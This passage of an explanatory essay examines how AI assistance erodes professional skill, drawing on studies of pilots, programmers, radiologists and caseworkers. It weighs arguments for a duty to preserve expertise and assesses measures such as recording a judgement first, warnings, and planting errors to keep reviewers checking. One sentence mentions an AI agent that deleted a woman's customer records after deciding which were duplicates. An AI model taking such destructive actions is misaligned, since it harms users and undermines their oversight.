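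In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested how precisely 126 randomly selected airline pilots could follow a radio beam down to the runway by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the beam than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

An earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each and the first officers about 3,400, but in the past month the captains had made only three or four landings each, while the first officers had made about 17. Seven captains and two first officers flew outside the limits required for their licence. The captains were also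 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, and either could have contributed to the difference. The 2016 study partly separates these explanations because it included captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul routes.

These results may be compatible with the finding that manual control survives, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while the later study measured average accuracy. A pilot can become less precise without leaving her assigned course. The long-haul pilots lacked practice partly because they rarely landed, so the studies are stronger evidence that skill depends on practice than that automation erodes it. Recent practice reading scans without AI may therefore do more to protect a radiologist's skill than 20 years of experience.

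Casner and colleagues warn that pilots who never mastered manual control may retain the skill less well. Experts who learn their work with AI from the start could be in the same position.

### Learning a programming library with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

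Programmers who had used the AI scored an average of about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference that would appear by chance about one time in a hundred if the AI had no effect. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skills closest to checking an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

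This is evidence of failure to acquire skill, because no participant had any knowledge of Trio to lose. The problem isn't limited to beginners, since more than half of the participants had been writing code for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six patterns of use:

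| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
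| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These 24 people averaged about 51 percent, which implies that programmers without AI scored roughly 66 percent. People who used the AI to understand the code therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI. Those who asked only about concepts took a couple of minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything.

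But the programmers chose these patterns themselves, and the groups are tiny. Someone who stops to ask why a piece of code works may be a better learner with or without AI, so telling everyone to ask such questions might not produce the same scores. Shen and Tamkin also gave people reasons to take shortcuts, much as many workplaces do, by paying a flat fee and telling them to finish as fast as they could. They expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which don't require users to think about what to ask.

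The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later or whether the group that had used the AI would catch up after a few more projects.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

How much experts practise depends partly on what their employers will pay for. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation can pay for training, or let staff do some of the work by hand to keep in practice. Without either, staff lose part of their skill in each period.

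The model adds up the evidence from three sources: what untrained people can see, the staff's trained skill, and the checker. If the total is E and the staff wrongly object to 5 percent of correct work, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√E − 1.645),

where Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. Untrained people contribute 0.25 to E. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the weakest checker adds 2.25 and the strongest adds 16, and neither adds anything when it is down.

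Suppose training would raise the staff's skill from 2 units to 3. With no checker, they would catch 120 more of every 1,000 errors. The gain would be 75 with the weakest checker and only one with the strongest, because the staff and that checker together already catch nearly everything. The training costs the same regardless, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it when the checker is better. Its staff still need the skill when the checker stops working, but the organisation weighs that need by how often it expects such breakdowns.

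The table shows the results for an organisation that has chosen the policy with the lowest total of costs and all the harm from missed errors. The results come from a simulation with assumed values, not from measurements of real staff.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
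| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much better than the 12.6 percent people untrained for the task would detect. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but it comes too late to help anyone harmed at the start.

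The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker prevents more harm overall. Skill therefore declines without anyone being careless. Over a long run that includes the checker's failures, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. If it bore only 30 percent of the harm, it would let skill decline further. With the intermediate checker, its staff would then detect 23 percent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 percent.

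The result depends on the checker replacing some of what skilled people contribute. If a tool gives information that only an expert can interpret, improving the tool may make that expertise more valuable. Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed, so retraining starts at once. But if a hospital changed its scanners and its AI kept producing confident but wrong readings, the hospital might not start retraining until somebody noticed the missed bleeds.

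Gan and Gan acknowledge that the colonoscopy and aviation studies don't isolate the process they describe. Testing it would mean following organisations after they buy a better checker, to see whether they cut back on practice and whether their staff then detect fewer errors when working without the checker.

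## Whether there is a duty to preserve professional skill

If AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans by themselves, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to prevent it. Doctors once tasted urine to detect diabetes, and engineers multiplied with slide rules. Better tools made those skills unnecessary, and few people think doctors and engineers did wrong by losing them. Natali, Marconi and colleagues report in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* that optimists see AI in the same way, as a tool like the stethoscope that adds to what doctors can do.

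Keeping a skill also takes time and may harm patients. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 10 percent of scans when she works alone, while a tool is wrong on 6 percent. If she reads 500 scans a year without the tool to stay in practice, she will get about 20 more of them wrong than the tool would have. Her hospital can avoid much of this harm by running the tool after she has finished, but reading without it still takes extra time that she could have spent on other patients.

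Anyone who believes that professionals have a duty to preserve their skill has to explain how losing it differs from losing the ability to use a slide rule. Calculators almost never make mistakes, anyone can test one against another, and nobody relies on accountants to catch a calculator's errors, as they do on experts to catch an AI's. *The oversight paradox*, a guest article published by the World Economic Forum, adds that calculators took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, whereas AI is changing expert work within months. That speed leaves a profession less time to find out whether a skill still matters before the people who have it retire, though it is not itself a reason to keep the skill.

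### Overseers need practice

The most common argument for a duty treats skill as part of a safeguard:

1. A hospital relies on its radiologists to catch the AI's errors.
2. They can catch those errors only if they can read scans well themselves.
3. They stay able to read scans well only by practising.
4. Anyone who relies on a safeguard to protect other people must keep it working.
5. So the hospital must make sure that its radiologists practise.

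Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, reaches the same conclusion about pathology, where AI can identify plasma cells in bone marrow. Doctors count these cells when they diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. He argues that hospitals should maintain pathologists' expertise however many samples the AI can handle, because oversight means little without it. Like Bainbridge, he finds it ironic that tools built mainly because these specialists are scarce and short of time may erode their skill.

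The second premise isn't true of every task, since people can often check work they couldn't do. A passenger who can't drive knows when a taxi has stopped at the wrong address. But a radiologist checking a report of "no bleed" has to search the scan much as she would without the report. The argument therefore applies only to skills where checking an answer takes about the same ability as producing it.

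A more serious weakness is that the argument fails if the hospital no longer needs oversight. When a tool's errors become so rare that checking does more harm than good, the hospital should stop relying on radiologists to check each report, and the first premise becomes false. A defender can reply that the hospital knows the error rate only because skilled people have established the right answers for a sample of scans, and that they will have to do so again when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. This is true, but an audit needs only a few skilled radiologists, not the whole department. For some conditions, surgery or a later test reveals the answer anyway.

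AI reduces the need for experts least where their judgement is the only standard. Gitau points out that when two specialists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. If specialists stopped applying that standard, a hospital could test a new AI only by comparing its answers with old labels.

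### Moral skill

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, gives a reason to preserve some skills even if machines make equally good decisions. She writes about soldiers and autonomous weapons, but others have applied similar arguments to nurses and doctors. Her approach is virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that focuses on good character and how people acquire it. An honest person, for example, wants to tell the truth and has learned whom to tell, when and how. Vallor calls this know-how moral skill.

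Practical wisdom is the broader ability to see what a particular situation requires and respond well. *Practical wisdom in medicine* (Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin, 2026) describes it as including understanding of the context, deliberation, and emotion guided by reason, all directed at the patient's good.

Vallor's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Professionals need moral skill to act well reliably.
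2. They develop it only by repeatedly making morally serious decisions and learning from the results.
3. If AI makes those decisions, professionals lose that practice.
4. Losing moral skill is bad even if the AI decides at least as well as they did.
5. So there is a reason to keep people making some of these decisions.

Moral skill isn't enough for virtue, because a doctor may know how to comfort a patient and not bother, but a doctor who wants to comfort a patient will fail without it. Vallor doubts that anyone can learn such skills from textbooks, or that practice in a simulator is morally serious enough to teach them. She supports the fourth premise by comparing moral skill with craft. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, she thinks we would regret it if no human could make them. *Carebots and Caregivers* similarly argues that caring for people has moral value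 for the carer as well as the person receiving care.

There is less evidence for moral deskilling than for technical deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* proposes testing the idea with psychology experiments, arguing that society can't wait for a long-term study. The third premise is plausible, but a caseworker who makes fewer serious decisions at work still makes serious decisions elsewhere in her life.

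#### Hovd's objection

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, builds his main objection on this last point. He argues that Vallor must assume that military virtue is a distinct kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If courage in war is a form of ordinary courage, a decent person already has most of what she needs and only has to understand the new situation. He uses a case that Vallor herself admires. In 1968, while American soldiers were murdering hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd suggests that Thompson's upbringing, which included the scouts, church and a family that denounced racism, helped prepare him for this. He adds that if only war could teach people to judge conduct in war, civilians would have no basis for overseeing an army.

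Hovd is right that professionals don't learn their morals from scratch at work. But a kind and fair person who has never handled a benefit claim may not realise that a claimant who gives short answers could be frightened rather than evasive. She learns this by meeting claimants. If she stopped meeting them, she might become less perceptive, even if she stayed just as kind.

Hovd also argues that ethical knowledge can move from professionals into technology and institutions, and that this is largely harmless unless the institution loses it. For example, a benefits agency could write a rule that nobody loses money for missing an appointment in the week after a death in the family. Such rules cover situations that somebody foresaw, but the agency still needs a perceptive person to notice the ones they leave out. Hovd himself worries more about scale. Automation can let an institution act on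 a larger scale than its staff grasp, so a caseworker who would recognise one unjust suspension of benefits might not notice that a system had made ten thousand.

#### Reading scans and deciding claims

Vallor's argument covers only moral skills, but professionals use other skills too. According to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, all judgement has a moral dimension because it draws on capacities such as imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. That seems too broad for reading scans. A radiologist can see a bright patch without imagining how the patient feels, though she needs moral skill to decide how to word an uncertain finding or whether it justifies waking a surgeon. An AI that finds bleeds can leave those decisions to her.

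Deciding a benefit claim can be different. Whether a claimant's income is below the limit is a factual question, but to decide whether he had a good reason for missing an appointment, the caseworker has to listen to him, judge whether he is telling the truth and consider how stopping his payments would harm him. If she only approves an AI's answer, she no longer does any of this. *From data to meaning* draws the same contrast in nursing, between consulting a device and exercising one's own judgement.

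Losing a technical skill might help people develop moral ones. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people should often give priority to systems that free up their judgement for other matters, and that they may gain humanistic skills as they lose technical ones. A doctor who spends less time studying scans, for example, could spend more time talking to patients. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that doctors may instead become so preoccupied with interpreting the AI's results that they deal less with patients. Much depends on whether the hospital lets doctors use the time they save for patients or gives them more cases.

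A claimant can fairly ask why he should accept a worse decision so that a caseworker can practise her moral skills. Vallor suggests restricting automated warfare to contexts where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate. Applying this standard to benefits would keep caseworkers making decisions even where an AI made noticeably fewer mistakes, which is hard to justify to the people those mistakes affect. She also suggests that AI could point out morally important facts, or give people feedback on their past decisions, while they continue to decide. This avoids most of the conflict between preserving skill and making better decisions. For example, a tool could tell the caseworker that a claimant had recently left hospital, which would give her more to judge.

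### What professions owe to those who come later

A profession may also owe it to other people to keep a skill alive, whether or not its members benefit from having it:

1. People in the future will sometimes need experts who can work without AI, or who can judge and replace it.
2. Learners acquire such expertise largely by practising with people who have it, so it is hard to recover once those people have gone.
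3. Today's professionals learned from their predecessors and can pass the skill on at a reasonable cost.
4. It is wrong to expose others to serious harm in order to save a reasonable cost.
5. So today's professions should pass the skill on.

Trainees have the most direct claim, because their hospital has agreed to teach them. *Ontological deskilling* describes the concern that automation deprives them of repetition and correction. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, uses "no-skilling" for the loss of the settings where people would acquire skills and virtues. An experienced radiologist may notice what she is losing, but a trainee who has never read ordinary scans alone can't tell what he has missed, and he may go on to sign reports for thirty years. However, his claim is to the skills his career will require, and he wouldn't benefit from being taught ones he will never use.

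Future patients have a claim to have professional skill preserved, because they could be harmed if an AI failed and nobody could take over. Society also has an interest in preserving it. If nobody could read scans, a health service would struggle to tell whether a supplier's new AI was better than its old one, or to replace the supplier if it raised its prices. Developers often train these tools on images that experts have labelled, so a new disease might require experts to label new images.

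The best objection to a duty to preserve skill is that we owe future people good lives, not our own skills. A second AI system, built independently of the first, might protect them better than radiologists who can work alone. We can't know which they will need. But a profession can give up a skill later, and once it has, it may need many years to train new experts and may have nobody to teach them. This is a reason to be slow to give up a skill while its value is uncertain.

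That reply alone would also justify keeping slide rules. It is convincing only for skills that take a long time to rebuild and whose absence could do serious harm. Even then, it may be enough for a minority of practitioners to keep the skill, if they can teach others when needed.

### Four skills compared

The three arguments give different results for different skills.

| Skill | Do people need it to oversee AI? | Is it a moral skill? | Would later generations need it? |
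|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Only rough estimation | No | Mostly not |
| Auscultation (listening to the heart and lungs) | Sometimes | Not in itself | Yes, where scanners are scarce |
| Sentencing | Yes, if AI advises judges | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking bad news | Only if AI helps to do it | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone needs long division, but a nurse should notice when a misplaced decimal point makes a dose ten times too large. Rough estimation is easy to learn and helps people catch typing errors that a calculator would carry through to the result. The duty therefore covers a small part of mental arithmetic, which schools can teach with little effort.

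Natali and colleagues list physical examination, which includes auscultation, among the skills at risk from AI. An ultrasound scan can show a leaking heart valve that a doctor with a stethoscope has to infer from a murmur. A cardiologist with a scanner at hand could therefore probably let some of this skill fade, but a doctor in a remote clinic without one can't. Medicine has reason to preserve auscultation in some places without requiring every specialist to excel at it.

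All three arguments apply to sentencing. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* discusses Chiao's view that we should compare AI with the courts we have, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. It replies that we need to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement. No later test can reveal the just sentence the way surgery can reveal a tumour, so assessing the AI requires someone who can judge sentences well. Current judges' inconsistency and bias are good reasons to improve their judgement, possibly with AI's help, but not to let it disappear.

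Breaking bad news is the clearest example of a skill that doctors have a duty to preserve for reasons other than overseeing AI. A doctor telling a man that his cancer has spread has to judge how much he wants to know, notice when he has stopped taking it in, and stay with him while he is upset. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that an AI can process signs of suffering but can't respond to the patient as a suffering person, and that leaving these conversations to an AI could be a form of negligence. Some patients may prefer to read difficult news alone first. A hospital can let them, but it still needs doctors who can talk to them afterwards. Trainees learn to do this partly by having such conversations themselves.

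### Who has to keep the skills alive

Professionals bear part of the duty, but they can't meet it alone. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) objects that expecting individuals to cultivate moral skill by their own efforts risks blaming them too much when they lose it. A radiologist can't practise reading scans without the tool if her hospital has built it into the viewing software and expects a report every few minutes. The World Economic Forum article likewise treats practice as an institutional requirement rather than a matter of individuals' good intentions.

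Employers have the control needed to preserve professional skill, but not always the incentive. For example, a city might have two hospitals whose radiologists often move between them. Each hospital can spend $1 million a year on training and practice, which produces $1.6 million in benefits, but half of those benefits go to the other hospital because staff move. The table shows what one hospital gains or loses.

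| | The other hospital trains | The other hospital doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital trains | Gains $0.6 million | Loses $0.2 million |
| This hospital doesn't train | Gains $0.8 million | $0 |

Each hospital is $0.2 million better off if it doesn't train, whatever the other does. If each considers only its own finances, neither trains and both gain nothing, whereas each would gain $0.6 million if both trained. This is a collective action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

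The problem gets worse with more employers. If the benefits were spread equally over ten hospitals, a hospital that trained alone would get back only $0.16 million of the $1 million it spent. But a hospital that kept more than 62.5 percent of the benefits would recover its costs whatever the others did. A remote hospital whose staff rarely leave might keep that much.

Shared knowledge can suffer in a similar way. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She does all the work, while everyone shares the benefit of that added knowledge. If an AI gives her the diagnosis, her patient may do just as well, but she adds nothing to what medicine knows. When enough people rely on AI in this way, general knowledge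 declines, and eventually so does the AI that depends on it.

Kallel and El Louadi stress that such a collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply, which professional norms or curiosity may prevent. The model includes no estimate of how sharply people do so. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may have stopped working problems out together, or may be doing so where researchers can't see.

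A hospital that tells its patients a radiologist checks the AI's work owes them a competent radiologist, and other hospitals' failure to train radiologists doesn't excuse it from that duty. It can meet the duty by hiring radiologists that other hospitals trained, but only while there are enough of them. Maintaining the supply takes a regulator or professional body that can make every hospital contribute, and hospitals that benefit from the supply have a duty to do their share.

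## How to keep experts judging for themselves, and when to take them out of the decision

A hospital can get little from its radiologists' skill if they see the AI's answer before they look at the scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

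The hospital can change what the radiologist sees and when. It can also reward her for checking, or stop asking her to check some scans.

### Recording a judgement first

The software can hide the AI's output until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, then show her the output and let her revise that reading. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a task that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think.

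Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with 199 online participants. Each saw photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

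| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced deference to wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing function were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for those who saw its suggestion immediately, and this loss offset most of their gain on the other questions. The three forcing functions worked about equally well, so it's unclear whether answering first helps more than a simple delay. Participants who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose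 a design by asking staff which one they prefer.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of having trainee teachers in China answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the recommendations each trainee saw were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished his work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that his silence showed a lack of engagement.

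When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it chose the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw it first. When it was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent. Both groups could revise their answers, so a second look alone doesn't explain the difference. But Yan did not preregister the analysis, and a panel of experts decided which answers were right.

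Whether answering first improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If Yan's figures are right, answering first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI errs in more than about 6 percent of cases. The 1-point loss could be due to chance, but Yan's data are also consistent with a larger loss. If the true loss were 5 points, the AI would have to err in more than about 24 percent of cases for answering first to improve overall accuracy.

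This may be why a trial with a better AI found no benefit from answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who consulted it from the start did about 9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups beat the 75 percent that doctors scored with conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which scored 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives both figures).

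In the trial, doctors who answered before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that its supposedly independent analysis drew on what they had written. If so, its agreement was weaker evidence that they were right than it seemed. A hospital can prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

A first judgement also can't help an expert who would have been wrong anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 percent), and the pathologists agreed with it in 93 of those. That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. The AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one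 in only 12, while 477 diagnoses across the trial went from wrong to right. The larger problem with this tool was that the pathologists and the AI had difficulty with the same cases.

The best reason to record first judgements may therefore be that they let the hospital see how the radiologist reads without the AI and where the two disagree. A random tenth of her scans might be enough for this, which would preserve most of the time the tool saves. She could still type "normal" without looking, but the hospital would notice because her first readings would miss nearly every bleed the AI had flagged.

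Hiding the tool's output can also harm patients by delaying an urgent warning, such as a flagged bleed, until she has finished reading. In an emergency department, the software should show the warning after a minute or two, or not hide it at all.

### Prompts and warnings

A hospital might prefer a quicker prompt, such as a box where the radiologist enters another possible diagnosis before she signs. The evidence for such prompts, known as forcing functions, is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and links this to the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

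Telling people that the AI makes mistakes is even easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classifying tissue samples, in which such a warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Participants classified only 60 samples in the first phase, so the results don't show whether a warning still works after people have seen it every day for a year. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's distinction between sensitivity and response bias implies that a warning may also make people overturn more correct outputs.

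Prompts also help some people more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that forcing functions help people more if they already enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such measures could widen the gap between these people and those who don't enjoy it. In a hospital, the measures would then do the least for patients of the least reflective doctors, who most need the protection.

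Time pressure is another obstacle. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people assessing pathology images gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and time pressure pulled their answers closer to the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective prompts frustrating. A radiologist with thirty seconds per scan will probably learn to click through any box the hospital adds, so the hospital should add few boxes and give her time to answer them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers put friction at strategic points in an AI agent's work. The woman whose agent asked for 31 approvals would have been safer if, before deleting her records, it had shown her a single prompt explaining how it had decided which customers were duplicates.

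### Explanations that are easy to check

An AI tool can also explain its output, for example by highlighting the part of the scan that suggests a bleed. AI Watchdog cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, checking a route drawn through a maze is easier than finding one, but a paragraph explaining why a patient probably has a rare disease may take as long to check as making the diagnosis from scratch.

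A good explanation makes checking easier. At a 2 percent error rate, the self-interested radiologist skipped a check that was worth $3.10 to her because it took $20 worth of effort. If a highlighted region reduced that effort to $3 worth, she would check.

This kind of explanation helps her catch a false alarm, because she can look at the highlighted patch and see that it isn't blood. It helps much less with a missed bleed, the error most likely to kill the patient, because a report of "no bleed" has no patch to highlight. She can check that report only by searching the whole scan.

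The meal experiment had the same difficulty. The simulated AI overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and gave sensible-looking figures for replacing a different one. Participants could discover the error only by checking the photograph for an ingredient missing from the AI's list. Of those shown the explanation, only 8 percent found the right ingredient, compared with 49 percent of people who had no AI.

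*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Before a hospital treats explanations as a safeguard, it should test whether its own staff catch more errors with them than without.

### Rewarding experts for catching seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant a known error in a random share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. They propose this because bonuses for correct final decisions become very expensive as an AI improves.

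In their simplest case, effort e runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of errors the reviewer catches. Effort costs her e²/2. If the seeding rate is ρ and the bonus is b, a little more effort raises her expected bonus at a rate of ρb and her cost at a rate of e, so she increases her effort until

e = ρb.

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose we measure money in units of $40, so that full effort on a report costs the radiologist the equivalent of $20. The hospital seeds an error in 5 percent of drafts and pays her $640, or 16 units, for each seeded error she corrects. She chooses an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 and catches 80 percent of errors, including the AI's own. Her bonuses average 0.05 × 0.8 × $640 = $25.60 a report.

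The hospital would have to offer $1,600 per correct report to get the same effort if the AI were wrong in 2 percent of cases, and $32,000 if it were wrong in 0.1 percent. With seeded errors, it pays an average of $25.60 per report in both cases. Seeding 10 percent of drafts and paying $320 for each planted error she catches would produce the same effort at the same average cost in bonuses, but she would spend more of her time on planted errors.

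The scheme has a loophole when a task has only two possible answers. A radiologist who reversed every draft without looking would correct every seeded error and collect every bonus. In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer who makes no effort accepts the AI's output, so this can't happen. The hospital could close the loophole by including as many drafts it knows are right as seeded errors, and deducting $640 for each correct draft she overturns. Reversing everything would then earn her nothing on average.

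She might also learn to recognise the seeded errors. If she thought an ordinary draft had only a 4 percent chance of containing one, her effort on ordinary drafts would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If she could always tell which drafts were seeded, it would fall to zero. Yin and colleagues suggest using real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, because these look exactly like the AI's other mistakes. But somebody caught all of them, so a radiologist who finds 80 percent of such errors may find far fewer of the kind that nobody noticed.

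Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers who behave as the model assumes. Airport security is a practical precedent for the seeding, but not for the payment rule. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so the test images give them something to find and let their supervisors measure how often they find it.

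#### Whether seeding deceives the reviewer

A seeded draft presents a false finding as if the AI had produced it. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, this need not deceive the radiologist, because the employer announces the seeding rate and the bonus in advance. If she knows that one draft in twenty contains a planted error, she has no false belief about her work. She just doesn't know which drafts contain the errors.

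Secret seeding is harder to defend, and it can't provide the incentive because the expert responds to the seeding rate she believes in. For the same reason, a hospital could be tempted to lie about the rate. If it announced 5 percent but seeded 1 percent, it would get the same effort for a fifth of the bonuses until she noticed how rarely it paid them. That would deceive her and cheat her out of money.

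She may still object to constant testing even if she knows the rules. She could lose her job over a poor score, although planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter in her speciality. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme involves monitoring and call for fair pay, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. A hospital could reasonably agree in advance that scores will decide bonuses and training but not dismissals. It should also tell her how often the AI is wrong without the planted errors. Otherwise she will see errors in about 7 percent of drafts when the AI's own rate is 2 percent, and may trust it too little when she has to decide quickly.

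#### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

An error planted in a real patient's report could harm him if the radiologist missed it. The safest tests use old scans, under invented names, whose correct diagnosis the hospital already knows, so no patient is waiting for the result. The software should keep these reports from leaving the department and reveal the test as soon as the radiologist signs.

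That doesn't remove every risk. If she sees a large bleed on a test scan, she may phone the emergency department before signing, and a doctor there may leave a patient to look for someone who doesn't exist. The software could prevent this by revealing the test as soon as she opens the contact details. Test scans also delay real patients. If she reads 100 scans in a shift at three minutes each, adding five test scans takes another 15 minutes. A hospital should probably stop adding them when the queue is long, but not so predictably that she stops checking whenever she is busy.

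Planting errors in current patients' reports doesn't require a library of old scans, but it's much harder to justify. The patient gains nothing from the planted error in his report, and a software fault could send that report to his doctor. The radiologist would also have to read the scan again with the genuine draft, just as an airport screener can examine the real bag again once the test picture disappears. Few radiology departments would have time for this.

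### Giving experts a weaker AI

Both Dell'Acqua and Athey et al. suggested that an employer might choose a less accurate AI so that people keep putting effort into their own judgement. The employer could make a good tool worse, or choose a tool whose mistakes differ from the expert's.

The second idea is stronger. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Alex Moehring's research suggests that a slightly weaker AI can improve a team's performance if it learned from information the human doesn't have. Suppose a radiologist is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. One tool is wrong in 60 cases, and she is also wrong in 30 of those. Another tool is wrong in 80 cases, but its errors are independent of hers, so they would both be wrong in only about 8.

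| | More accurate tool | Less accurate, independent tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool alone | 60 | 80 |
| Cases where both are wrong | 30 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 100 | 164 |
| Errors left if investigation is right 80% of the time | 50 | 41 |

The less accurate tool leads to fewer errors here, even if the radiologist works no harder with it, but someone has to investigate 64 more disagreements. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* adds that a weak AI can make people less accurate than they would be alone if they count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays.

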